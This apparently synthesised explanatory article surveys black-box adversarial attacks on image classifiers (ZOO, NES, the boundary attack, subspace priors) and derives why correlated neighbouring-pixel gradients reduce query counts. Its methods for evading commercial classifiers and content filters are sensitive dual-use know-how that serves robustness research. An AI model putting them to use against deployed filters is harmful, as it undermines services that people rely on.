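# Using the correlation of neighbouring pixels to cut query counts in black-box attacks on image classifiers

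## Black-box attacks and why the number of pixels sets their cost

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "tiger cat" or "bus". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels it wrongly. Researchers call the change a perturbation. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute a good perturbation almost immediately. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and can only send pictures to the classifier and read its answers. Sending one picture and getting its answer counts as one query.

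Queries take time and cost money, and a naive attack needs hundreds of thousands of them for a single photograph because it treats every colour value of every pixel as a separate quantity to raise or lower. Neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be alike, and the useful changes to them are also alike to a degree. Many attacks therefore try to reduce the number of queries by searching among blocky or smooth perturbations instead of treating each pixel separately.

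### Goal, access and budget

Let x be the original picture, y its correct label and x′ the changed picture. The attacker has to keep x′ close to x. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, notes that two measures of closeness dominate the literature. An ℓ∞ bound limits the largest change to any pixel value. If values run from 0 to 1 and the bound ε is 0.05, the attacker may change every value by up to 0.05. An ℓ2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares), so the attacker may change a few values a lot or all of them very little.

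The same ε allows changes of very different sizes under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds. Changing every value in a 299 by 299 colour picture by 0.05 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 26. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) uses an ℓ2 bound of 5 for pictures of this size.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, which is much harder on ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used in most of the experiments.

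Black-box attacks also differ in what the classifier returns. A score-based attack uses the model's class scores or probabilities, while a hard-label (or "decision-based") attack uses only the predicted class. Commercial services have offered both kinds of output and some in between. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, mention Google Cloud Vision, which gave confidence scores for only some top classes, and photo-tagging apps that showed labels without scores. Other attacks send few queries or none. The attacker trains a substitute network, attacks it with full access to its gradients and hopes that the result also works on the target. These attacks raise different questions, mostly about how similar the two networks are.

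A query budget caps the number of queries per picture. Under the usual rule, as stated in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), an attack fails on a picture if it uses up the budget before finding an adversarial example within the bound. The failure rate is the share of pictures on which the attack fails. Queries can also cost money. Ilyas and colleagues quote a 2018 price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries, after a free allowance, for a content filter sold by Clarifai. At that price, an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400.

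### One gradient, 268,204 queries

A score-based attacker searches for an adversarial image by increasing a loss L. A common choice for L is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. When L rises above zero, the classifier has changed its answer.

With the weights in hand, an attacker would compute the input gradient ∇L, the vector that says how fast the loss changes with each pixel value, and follow it in steps:

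xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sₜ)

Here η is the step size, sₜ is a direction taken from the gradient, and Π is a projection that moves the picture back to the nearest point inside the bound whenever a step leaves it. Under an ℓ2 bound, sₜ is the gradient rescaled to length 1. Under an ℓ∞ bound, it is the sign of each gradient entry, +1 or −1, because every pixel value has the same allowance and the steepest permitted move uses all of it everywhere. The projection in the ℓ∞ case clips each value to within ε of the original. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent, even though the attacker moves up the gradient. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) reports that some white-box attacks on an ImageNet network need only about ten gradients, whereas black-box attacks took on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 queries.

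A black-box attacker can follow the same procedure with an estimated gradient. The basic tool is the finite difference. Choose a direction v, take a tiny step of size h along it, and compare the losses:

⟨∇L(x), v⟩ ≈ (L(x + h·v) − L(x)) / h

The left side is the inner product of the gradient with v, which is the slope of the loss in that direction. A smaller h gives a more accurate estimate of this slope until rounding and noise in the returned scores outweigh the difference, so attackers tune h.

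If v changes only one pixel value, the formula yields one entry of the gradient, so the attacker has to go through the pixel values one at a time to get them all. Inception v3, an ImageNet network that serves as the target in much of this literature, takes pictures of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 inputs. A single gradient therefore takes 268,204 queries, one for the unchanged picture and one for each input. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives the same figure. At Clarifai's old price, those queries cost around $640 for one step on one photograph.

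*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) was the first such attack carried out on networks of this size. It measures each slope from both sides, at x + h·v and x − h·v, which is more accurate but doubles the number of queries for a full gradient estimate to 536,406. To avoid making that many queries at each step, the attack picks 128 input coordinates at random, estimates the slopes for those alone, updates them and repeats with another batch. Even with this and other query-saving measures, it needed hundreds of thousands of queries on ImageNet.

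### How little of the gradient an attacker needs

Chen and colleagues also remarked that successful attacks seldom depend on an accurate gradient, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured this. They computed the true gradient signs for 1,000 random ImageNet images, set a chosen fraction of the signs correctly, filled in the rest by coin toss, and took one step under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. With a randomly chosen 20% of the signs set correctly, the classifier misclassified more than 60% of the images.

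When 20% of the gradient signs are known and the rest are guessed at random, about 60% of all signs are correct, because half the guesses are right by chance. To first order, the loss changes by ε times the sum of all gradient entries, each multiplied by its chosen sign. The guessed entries cancel on average, so the step achieves about a fifth of what it would with every sign correct. A fifth is often enough, because the small contributions of a network's 268,203 inputs add up.

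The 60% may overstate the attack's success, because a classifier mislabels some photographs even without an attack. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly repeated the experiment and counted only pictures that the network had first labelled correctly, 792 out of 1,000 on ImageNet. They report that getting the signs right for the largest 30% of gradient entries is enough for a misclassification rate of about 70%, both on ImageNet and on two collections of small pictures, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). Under ℓ2 bounds, the rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 dropped markedly. A rough gradient is therefore still enough, but how rough it can be depends on the bound and the data.

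Even so, an attacker who measures inputs one at a time needs more than 53,000 queries to learn a fifth of the signs. The number of queries still grows with the input size if the attacker ignores magnitudes and learns only signs. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly cite a lower bound for an idealised game in which the attacker proposes a full set of n signs and learns exactly how many are wrong, a count that a real classifier doesn't return. To be able to identify every possible pattern of signs, the attacker needs at least n / log₂(n + 1) proposals, which is roughly 14,900 for Inception v3.

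### Natural evolution strategies

An attacker can also change all the inputs at once, at random, many times, instead of measuring them one by one. Ilyas and colleagues did this in their 2018 attack, using a general optimisation method called natural evolution strategies (NES).

1. Draw a random noise picture u, with an independent normally distributed number for every pixel value. Pair it with its mirror image −u. Repeat until there are n noise pictures in n/2 pairs.
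2. For each pair, query the classifier at x + σu and at x − σu, where σ is small (0.001 in their experiments).
3. Weight each u by the difference between the two losses and add up the results. Divided by nσ, the sum is the gradient estimate.
4. Take one projected gradient step with the signs of the estimate.
5. Start again from the new picture, and stop when the classifier gives the wanted label or the budget runs out.

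Each noise picture enters the sum with a positive weight if it raises the loss and a negative weight if it lowers it, so the average generally points in a direction that increases the loss. Step 3 is a finite difference as before, but along random directions instead of single inputs. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) still describes this kind of random-direction estimator as widely used.

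Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per gradient estimate. Their targeted attacks on Inception v3 with ε = 0.05 succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 pictures, with a median of 11,550 queries. That is enough for about 231 steps, and less than a twentieth of the queries needed to compute one exact gradient.

Each of those steps follows a very poor estimate of the gradient. Fifty queries in mirrored pairs probe 25 directions. If the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, 25 random directions in 268,203 dimensions capture on average 25/268,203 of its squared length, so the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.01. For any single pixel value, the estimated sign is right only slightly more than half the time. The attack works because hundreds of slightly favourable steps add up.

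The same fraction explains why the number of queries grows with the number of pixels. With k random directions in d dimensions, the captured share is k/d, so an attacker who wants estimates of a given quality needs queries in proportion to d. Doubling the height and width of the picture quadruples the number of queries. Zheng and colleagues find that pictures far from the classifier's decision boundary also take more queries across a range of attacks. The attacker cannot control that distance but can freely choose which directions to search.

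An average query count can make an attack look more efficient than it is if it covers only successes. In the tests in *Prior Convictions*, untargeted NES attacks under an ℓ∞ bound averaged 1,735 queries with a budget of 10,000, but this average excludes the 22.2% of pictures on which the attack failed. If every failure used its full budget, the average over all pictures was about 3,600. Query counts are therefore hard to interpret without failure rates. They can even rank two attacks in the wrong order, since the better attack's average also includes hard pictures on which the other failed.

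### The boundary attack

NES needs scores to measure a slope, because a tiny random change to the image almost always leaves the label the same. For classifiers that return only labels, Ilyas and colleagues estimated the score by adding random noise to the image many times and recording how highly the classifier still ranked the target label. Each estimate took 50 extra queries, and the median number of queries for a targeted attack rose to 2.7 million.

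The boundary attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) reverses the search. It starts with a picture that the classifier already labels wrongly, however different it looks from the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

1. Find a starting picture. For an untargeted attack, draw random pixel values until the classifier returns something other than the correct label. For a targeted attack, take any picture that the classifier assigns to the target class.
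2. Draw random noise, scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original, and adjust it so that adding it leaves that distance unchanged. The result is a sidestep around the original.
3. Query the new picture. If the correct label has come back, discard the sidestep and draw another.
4. If the label is still wrong, move a little way straight towards the original and query again. Keep the move if the label is still wrong.
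5. Adjust the two step sizes to the recent success rates and return to step 2, until the inward steps shrink to nothing or the budget runs out.

The attack moves along the boundary between the region where the classifier is right and the region where it is wrong. Over short distances, that boundary is nearly flat, so a random sidestep should land on either side about equally often. If far fewer than half of the sidesteps keep the wrong label, they are too long for the boundary to count as flat, and the attack shortens them.

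The perturbation starts out very large and shrinks, with no limit on its size along the way, and the attack succeeds once it is small enough. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet network, the boundary attack took about 1.2 million queries per picture to converge, averaged over 20 pictures. DeepFool, which has full access to gradients, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the same network. Most attackers would stop before convergence, though. In one targeted example from the same work, about 10,000 queries produced a picture in which people saw a cat and no trace of a dog, but which the classifier still labelled "dalmatian". *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) reports that hard-label attacks need up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries.

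High dimension increases the number of queries here for much the same reason as in NES. A sidestep helps only to the extent that it moves the image deeper into the wrong-label region, making room for the next inward step. ResNet-50 takes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs, so a random step moves only about 1/388 of its length along any given direction. Nearly all of the movement is in directions that make no difference. Guo and colleagues attribute the inefficiency of both kinds of attack to this need to sample from the whole space of images.

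### Noise without preferences

Both procedures draw their noise independently for every pixel value, so no direction is more likely than any other. *Prior Convictions* proves that when there are far fewer queries than pixel values, the NES estimate nearly coincides with the least-squares estimate, which is the shortest vector that agrees with every measured slope. The least-squares estimate has the smallest error of all estimates that agree with the measurements, so there is little room to improve on NES by processing the same answers differently.

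The proof assumes that the gradient is an arbitrary vector about which the attacker knows nothing. This is too pessimistic for photographs, because the attacker has the picture and can study how photographs are structured and how classifiers in general respond to them without querying the target. Later attacks use this knowledge to choose which directions to try first. They keep the two procedures above almost unchanged but replace the noise with patterns such as square tiles or low-frequency cosine waves.

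## Why neighbouring pixels, and the gradients at them, are correlated

An attacker who replaces independent noise with tiles or low-frequency waves assumes that the input gradient has similar values at neighbouring pixels. Similarity between the pixels themselves doesn't guarantee this, because the gradient depends on the classifier as well as the image.

### Photographs

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, compared ways of encoding pictures of trees, rocks and bushes to understand how the mammalian visual system represents them. Vision scientists' standard tool for studying the statistics of such pictures is the power spectrum. Any picture is a sum of waves, from slow ones that brighten one side and darken the other to fast ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The power spectrum S(k) is the average squared strength of the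 waves at spatial frequency k. It is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between two pixels as a function of the displacement between them, so each determines the other.

In natural scenes the spectrum falls as a power of frequency:

S(k) = A / k^(2−η)

Here A is the overall contrast and η is a small correction. Ruderman and Bialek used luminance-calibrated images of 256 × 256 pixels and took the logarithm of each pixel's brightness relative to a reference level. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) gives η = 0.19 for Ruderman's data and notes that researchers have found this kind of law in very different image collections. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) tested 12,000 patches from the van Hateren collection of photographs and found that the spectrum followed a power law with a slope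 of about −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies.

With a slope of −2, the power of each wave falls as 1/k², while the number of distinct waves near frequency k grows in proportion to k. The total power between k and 2k is therefore the same for every k, and enlarging part of a photograph leaves its statistics unchanged. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, called this scale invariance perhaps the most notable property of natural images.

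The spectrum also determines how strongly neighbouring pixels are correlated. In a 256 × 256-pixel picture that follows 1/k² exactly, summing the waves gives a correlation of about 0.80 between adjacent pixels. The correlation is 0.66 at a distance of two pixels, 0.53 at four and 0.40 at eight, so it falls by about 0.13 with each doubling of the distance. With η = 0.19 the spectrum is a little flatter, and the correlation between adjacent pixels is nearer 0.7. Both figures for adjacent pixels are probably low for real photographs, because lens blur removes some of the finest detail. Either way, most of a photograph's variance is in its slow waves. Under the exact 1/k² law, the slowest quarter of the waves (those up to half the maximum frequency in each direction) carries about 87% of it.

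Two adjacent pixels usually show the same material on the same surface, and the light falling on it changes gradually, so their values are similar. Their values differ a lot when the edge of an object or a shadow runs between them, but few adjacent pairs have an edge between them. Pixels farther apart are more likely to be separated by an edge, so their values are less correlated.

Surfaces and light explain why the correlation is high, but its regular decline with distance also requires objects of many sizes. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) describes Ruderman's 1997 explanation, which treats a photograph as a collage of statistically independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. This fits an earlier experiment of his, reported in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, in which reducing every grey-scale picture to pure black and white moved η only from 0.19 to 0.20.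 The conversion removes all gradual shading within a region, so the regular decline must come mostly from how the regions are laid out.

### A smooth picture can have a rough gradient

Correlation between neighbouring pixels does not automatically make the gradients at them correlated. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, w·x, so its gradient is w for every image. If w looks like noise, the gradient looks like noise even for a photograph of clear sky, where neighbouring pixels are nearly identical.

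Training on smooth photographs can even favour a rough w. Suppose the pictures of two classes have different averages but vary around them in the same way, with Gaussian variation and a 1/k² power spectrum. Slow waves vary so much from picture to picture that they are poor evidence of the class, so the best linear weights divide each wave's share of the difference between the averages by the power at its frequency. This multiplies the weight on a wave of frequency k by a factor proportional to k².

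Training has the opposite effect. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of training pictures to w, so weights that start at zero remain a weighted sum of those pictures, and they pick up the slow waves first because those vary most. How far the two effects offset each other in a deep network is an empirical question. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) consider it intuitive that a network trained on spatially correlated pictures learns spatially correlated features, but they add that no one has proved it.

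### What a convolutional layer does to the gradient

There is a more direct reason to expect correlation, and it holds even for a picture of pure noise. Most of the classifiers in the attack literature begin with a convolutional layer, which slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the picture and outputs a weighted sum at each position. In one dimension, with filter weights wⱼ,

zᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ · xᵢ₊ⱼ

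Let δᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ be the upstream gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with output i. Pixel p enters output p − j with weight wⱼ, so by the chain rule the input gradient is

gₚ = Σⱼ wⱼ · δₚ₋ⱼ

Backpropagation through a convolutional layer slides the filter, flipped end to end, over the upstream gradient. Each entry of the input gradient is a weighted sum of a few upstream values, and the sums for two neighbouring pixels share most of those values.

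Suppose now that the upstream values have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another. The products of different δ's then average to zero, and the correlation between gradient entries s pixels apart is

C(s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · wⱼ₊ₛ / Σⱼ wⱼ²

The upstream variance cancels, so the correlation of the gradient is simply the autocorrelation of the filter.

The filter (1, 1, 1) adds up three adjacent pixels. Gradient entries at adjacent pixels share two of their three upstream values, so C(1) = 2/3. At distance 2 they share one, so C(2) = 1/3, and at distance 3 they share none. The filter (1, −1) takes the difference between two adjacent pixels. Gradient entries at adjacent pixels then share one upstream value with opposite signs, so C(1) = −1/2 and C(2) = 0. If raising one pixel helps the attacker, raising the next one therefore tends to hurt the attack.

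Trained first layers contain both blobs, which average a colour over a small area, and edge detectors, which subtract one side from the other. If each filter has its own uncorrelated upstream values, the filters' contributions to the covariance add. With one filter (1, 1, 1) and one filter (1, −1), the correlation at distance 1 is (2 − 1)/(3 + 2) = 1/5, and at distance 2 it is also 1/5. We can expect this kind of partial correlation in a real network. In two dimensions, a single edge detector produces positive correlation along the edge and negative correlation across it.

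If an attacker changes all pixels in a tile by the same amount, the attack depends on how much of the gradient remains when each entry is replaced by its tile's average. This averaging is an orthogonal projection, and the expected share of the gradient's squared length that it preserves equals the average correlation over all ordered pairs of pixels in a tile, including each pixel paired with itself, which has correlation 1. Of the nine ordered pairs in a one-dimensional tile of three pixels, three pair a pixel with itself, four are at distance 1 and two are at distance 2.

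| Filters in the layer | C(1) | C(2) | Share preserved by three-pixel tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 70% |
| (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1/5 | 1/5 | 47% |
| None (independent gradient entries) | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| (1, −1) | −1/2 | 0 | 11% |

If the entries are independent, the fraction that tiles preserve equals the fraction of dimensions that remain, one in three. With the difference filter, they preserve less. Tiles therefore help only to the extent that averaging filters, or something with the same effect, outweigh edge detectors.

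### Deeper layers, strides and pooling

Upstream values in a deep network are correlated because they have come back through the filters of later layers, each of which mixes neighbouring values in the same way. The correlation can therefore extend beyond the width of the first filter.

The gradient also depends on the image, through the activation function. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. During backpropagation, a δ passes through a unit only if the unit's output was positive. In an even patch of sky, neighbouring units receive nearly the same input, so they tend to pass or block their δs together. Across the outline of an object, the pattern of active units changes abruptly. This would make the gradient smoother where the image is smooth.

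A layer with stride 2 makes the gradient less smooth because it computes an output only at every second position. With the filter (1, 1, 1), even-numbered pixels then feed two outputs each and odd-numbered pixels only one. The variance of the gradient therefore alternates 2, 1, 2, 1 along the row, which is the highest frequency the pixel grid can hold. Neighbours still share an upstream value, and their correlation is slightly higher than before, at about 0.71. ResNet-50 and Inception v3 both begin with a stride-2 layer.

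Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small window, which makes neighbouring gradients less correlated. In a 2 × 2 window, the position with the largest value receives the whole upstream gradient and the other three receive zero. The gradient at the pooling layer's input therefore consists of isolated nonzero entries, which the earlier filters spread over neighbouring positions during backpropagation. Average pooling makes neighbouring gradients more correlated because it gives all four positions the same gradient.

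### Measurements on trained networks

The arithmetic allows the correlation to be strong, weak or negative, depending on the filters, so it has to be measured. Ilyas and colleagues measured it in *Prior Convictions*. They computed the true gradient at each of 5,000 random ImageNet images, averaged it over tiles of k × k pixels, separately for each colour channel, and stretched the result back to full size. They then computed the cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and the original.

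The cosine between the gradient and its tiled version stayed fairly high even for large tiles. The squared cosine is the share of the gradient's squared length that the tiles preserve. If the gradient's entries were independent, that share would be 1/k² for tiles of k × k pixels, and the cosine would be about 1/k, or 0.17 for 6 × 6 tiles. A cosine of 0.5 at that size would mean that the tiles preserve a quarter of the squared length in under 3% of the dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that an attacker can cut the dimension of the search by a factor of k² and still estimate a vector that points in much the same direction as the gradient.

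They also found that gradients at successive steps of an NES attack are alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. This correlation is between steps, not between neighbouring pixels. An attack can use both correlations at once, and it is then hard to tell from the query count alone which of them reduced it.

Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020), in *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the correlation directly instead of through tiles. They computed the autocorrelation of true gradients over windows of 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 pixels. The gradients came from 100 MNIST digits on a small convolutional network modelled on LeNet, and from 50 ImageNet images on a version of VGG16. In both sets they found substantial correlation between nearby gradient entries. The samples are small, but each ImageNet image contributes tens of thousands of pixel pairs per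 colour channel, so 50 images are enough to show whether a correlation exists on average.

The attack then treats the gradient as a draw from a Gaussian Markov random field, a normal distribution with a fixed pattern of correlations. The model is written in terms of Λ, the inverse of the covariance matrix. Λ has one parameter α on the diagonal, one parameter β for pixels directly beside or above one another, and a few more for diagonal neighbours and for the three colour values of the same pixel. The ratio −β/α is the partial correlation of two adjacent gradient entries, meaning their correlation once all other entries are known. The published settings give a ratio of 0.04 for VGG16, 0.10 for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for Inception v3.

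It would be tempting to read these as measurements of how smooth each network's gradient is. They are poor evidence for that. Sahu and colleagues fitted the ImageNet parameters without true gradients, from ten pictures with ten random noise directions each. An estimate of this type is the noise picture u multiplied by the slope along it, and its expected covariance is

‖g‖² · I + 2 · g gᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The first term comes from the noise and contains no correlation at all. The second contains the gradient's own structure, but spread over VGG16's 150,528 inputs it adds on average only about one part in 75,000 to each diagonal entry. The fits should therefore have come out close to independence, and it isn't clear what the larger couplings reflect. Sahu and colleagues also chose among simpler and richer versions of the model by how well the attack performed, so the couplings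 are best taken as settings of the attack.

A comparison on MNIST gives better evidence of whether the correlations matter. Sahu and colleagues ran the same attack with the fitted covariance and with an identity covariance, which treats all gradient entries as independent. The attack overtook a one-step white-box attack at around 75 queries when it used the fitted covariance, but with the identity covariance it stayed below the white-box attack from 20 to 200 queries, the full range tested.

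### Where the likeness breaks

An average over whole pictures can hide places where neighbouring gradients differ in sign. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*, suspected that this happens at the edges of objects. They scaled the pixel values of 50 random ImageNet pictures to between 0 and 1, then sorted all pairs of adjacent pixels into five groups by their difference in value, from at most 0.2 to more than 0.8. The share of pairs whose gradient entries had the same sign fell as this difference grew.

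Liu and colleagues qualify the spatial prior. They conclude that gradients at adjacent pixels tend to be alike if the pixels themselves are alike. The on-and-off pattern of ReLU units described above would produce this effect, but other explanations are possible. For example, edge detectors respond most strongly at outlines, and their negative correlations may dominate there.

Counting how often neighbouring gradient entries share a sign is a coarse measure of their correlation. For two normally distributed values with correlation C, the chance of equal signs is 1/2 + arcsin(C)/π. A correlation of 2/3 gives 73% agreement, and a correlation of 1/5 gives only 56%, compared with 50% for uncorrelated values. Counting signs also ignores the size of the entries. This suits an ℓ∞ attack step, which uses only signs, but under an ℓ2 bound large entries matter more. If a network recognises objects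 partly by their outlines, the entries along those outlines may be among the largest.

Few adjacent pixels differ by close to 0.8, the difference between nearly black and nearly white. The breakdown at strong edges therefore affects only a small part of the picture, which is consistent with the high average similarity that Ilyas and colleagues found for tiles. However, a tile that crosses an outline is likely to group pixels whose values an attacker would rather move in opposite directions.

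### The gradient's own power spectrum

People who use input gradients to explain a classifier's decisions tend to describe them as noisy, which seems to contradict the correlation described above. Mehrpanah and colleagues examined the noise by computing the gradient's power spectrum across the width and height of the picture, averaged over 1,000 pictures. They trained plain convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class extract from ImageNet), and varied how sharply the activation function bends at zero. ReLU has a corner there, which softplus replaces with a smooth curve.

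In all these collections, the sharper the bend in the activation function, the more of the gradient's power lay at high frequencies. On Imagenette, replacing ReLU with a smooth version roughly halved the average frequency of the gradient, from 0.390 to 0.202 on the paper's scale. ReLU's corner makes a unit's contribution to the gradient switch fully on or off between one position and the next, whereas with a smooth curve the contribution changes gradually. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also added considerably to the high frequencies. Skip connections, which carry values past some of the layers, had a slight effect, and depth had almost none. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet had a somewhat lower average frequency than ResNet-50 (0.222 against 0.263).

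So the roughness comes from the network's design, not from measurement error. An attacker may therefore face two networks that classify the same photographs about equally well but differ in how much of their gradient lies in smooth directions. The spectra also had bumps at middle frequencies and, in some cases, a rise at the very end. Mehrpanah and colleagues suspect that these reflect the networks' reliance on object edges. The rise at the end could also come from the grid patterns that strides and pooling produce.

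Their theory links the high-frequency part of the gradient's spectrum to how abruptly the network's output changes as pixel values change. It applies only to inputs with high spatial correlation, which they assume photographs have but do not measure. In their schematic example of unrelated neighbouring inputs, the gradient is irregular too, and its spectrum may no longer distinguish a smooth network from a sharp one. The smoothness of photographs therefore does matter to the argument, because it allows the gradient's spectrum to reflect the smoothness of the network.

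Before computing these spectra, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced each gradient value by its rank among all values in the picture, so that a few huge entries would not dominate. The share of squared length that a tile or a slow wave captures depends on those huge entries, so an attacker can't calculate it from the spectra. The spectra do show reliably that one network's gradient is rougher than another's.

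### Correlated, but not sparse

If the gradient has this much structure, an attacker might be able to do better than tiles. Compressive sensing is a set of methods for recovering a signal from far fewer measurements than it has entries, without knowing in advance which entries matter. The signal must be sparse, meaning that it can be written in some basis (a set of elementary patterns that are added together) with a few large coefficients and the rest close to zero. Finite differences along random directions are the kind of measurement these methods need.

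Ilyas and colleagues tested whether gradients are sparse, meaning that a few coefficients account for most of a gradient's length. They computed gradients through Inception v3 for 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and wrote each in three bases: single pixels, wavelets (small localised ripples at several scales) and principal components (the directions along which a data set varies most). They then measured how much of each gradient's length its k largest coefficients accounted for. None of the three bases concentrated the length significantly in the largest coefficients. They note that gradients could still be sparse in some other basis, but the result suggests that convolutional networks don't automatically produce sparse gradients.

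A gradient can be correlated without being sparse. Photographs are both, which is why they compress well, but the difference is one of degree. Take the pair of filters (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1), which gave a correlation of 1/5. The power spectrum of the resulting gradient is proportional to 5 + 2 cos ω + 2 cos 2ω, where ω runs from 0 for the slowest wave to π for the fastest. Integrating this spectrum shows that the slower half of the waves holds 63% of the squared length on average, compared with 50% for an uncorrelated gradient, and the slowest tenth holds 18% instead of 10%. The rest is still spread over thousands of fast waves, none of them negligible. Even with the filter (1, 1, 1) alone, the slowest tenth holds only 29%.

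An attacker therefore can't expect to find a few large coefficients and ignore the rest. But the correlation lets the attacker decide, before the first query, to search only among smooth patterns, where each direction holds more of the gradient than an average direction does. This can be worthwhile even when it misses most of the gradient, because a rough estimate is often enough to cause a misclassification.

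## How a smaller search space saves queries, and when it does not

The number of queries saved by searching only smooth patterns depends on how much of the gradient those patterns capture. A short derivation gives a formula for the saving.

### The limit without prior knowledge

An attacker measures the slope of the loss along q random directions. If these directions are the rows of a matrix A and g is the gradient, the slopes are y = Ag. The NES estimate of the gradient is Aᵀy. The least-squares estimate is Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y, where the extra factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the directions. Random directions hardly overlap in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so AAᵀ is close to the identity matrix and the correction changes almost nothing.

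Ilyas and colleagues bounded the difference in their theorem on NES and least squares. With probability at least 1 − p, the inner product of the least-squares estimate with g exceeds that of the NES estimate by at most a constant times

√( (q/d) · log³(q/p) ) · ‖g‖²

This bound goes to zero as the number of dimensions d grows, but it is loose. For d = 300,000 and 100 queries, the explicit version allows a difference of 5/4 · ‖g‖², although the inner product of the least-squares estimate with g can't exceed ‖g‖². By random-matrix theory, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ at that size lie within about 4% of 1, so the two inner products also differ by about 4% at most. The conclusion therefore holds even where the published constant is too weak to prove it.

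Without prior knowledge of g, the attacker can hardly improve on either estimate. The q slopes determine the part of g that lies in the span of the measured directions. The rest of g is equally likely to point in any direction within the remaining dimensions, so a guess about it is as likely to worsen the estimate as to improve it. For the same reason, no choice of the next direction is better than another, so only prior knowledge can save more queries.

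### The gain formula

Scale g to length 1 and let u₁, …, u_q be random directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The estimate is

ĝ = Σᵢ ⟨g, uᵢ⟩ · uᵢ

This is the projection of g onto the span of the directions, so the squared cosine of the angle between ĝ and g is the sum of the squared slopes ⟨g, uᵢ⟩². Over a complete set of d directions these squares would add up to 1. None of the directions is special, so each square is 1/d on average, and

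E[cos²] = q/d

Now let the attacker draw the directions from a search subspace of dimension m. The captured share ρ is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies inside this subspace. Over a complete set of m directions in the subspace, the squared slopes add up to ρ, so each is ρ/m on average:

E[cos²] = ρ · q/m, for q up to m

To reach a squared cosine of c, the attacker needs c·d directions in the full space and c·m/ρ in the subspace. Dividing one by the other gives the gain:

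gain = ρ · d/m

The attacker needs one query per direction plus one for the unchanged picture, or two per direction with mirrored pairs. A smaller search space reduces the query count by practically the same factor either way.

ResNet-50 takes d = 150,528 inputs. Tiles of 8 × 8 pixels, with a separate value for each colour, reduce this to 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 dimensions. If the tiles capture a quarter of the gradient's squared length, and the attacker wants an estimate whose squared cosine with the gradient is 0.01 (a cosine of 0.1), the tiles take about 94 queries and the full space takes about 1,505, or 16 times as many.

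A captured share of 0.25 may be generous for so few dimensions. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) report an attack on ResNet-18, which takes pictures of the same size. They could reach a subspace that had a sixteenth of the dimensions (9,408) and held half of the gradient's length, or a quarter of its squared length. The gain is then 4, and the same estimate takes 376 queries.

### The ceiling

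Once the attacker has measured m directions, further measurements in the subspace add no information, and the squared cosine stays at ρ. In the example with 8 × 8 tiles, this limits the cosine to 0.5. A search of the full space would need 37,632 directions to reach the same cosine, far more than attackers usually measure for one estimate, so the limit matters little.

The ceiling matters when the subspace is very small. With m = 3, for example, the attacker can only shift each colour channel uniformly across the picture. If these three dimensions held 0.1% of the gradient's squared length, the gain would be about 50, but the squared cosine could not reach 0.01. The gain formula therefore applies only to target squared cosines below ρ.

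### A random subspace gains nothing

A random m-dimensional subspace captures m/d of the gradient's squared length on average. Its gain is 1, so reducing the dimension doesn't save queries by itself. A useful subspace, whether built from tiles or low-frequency waves, has to capture more than the average for subspaces of its size.

In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) tested random subspaces on CIFAR-10, where each picture has 3,072 dimensions. They drew a random subspace for each of 1,000 pictures and searched within it for an attack on a wide residual network, using at most 2,000 queries per picture. With 2,000-dimensional subspaces, the attack failed on about 10% of the pictures, much as it did in the full space, and still needed many queries. Above roughly 500 dimensions, neither the failure rate nor the query counts changed much.

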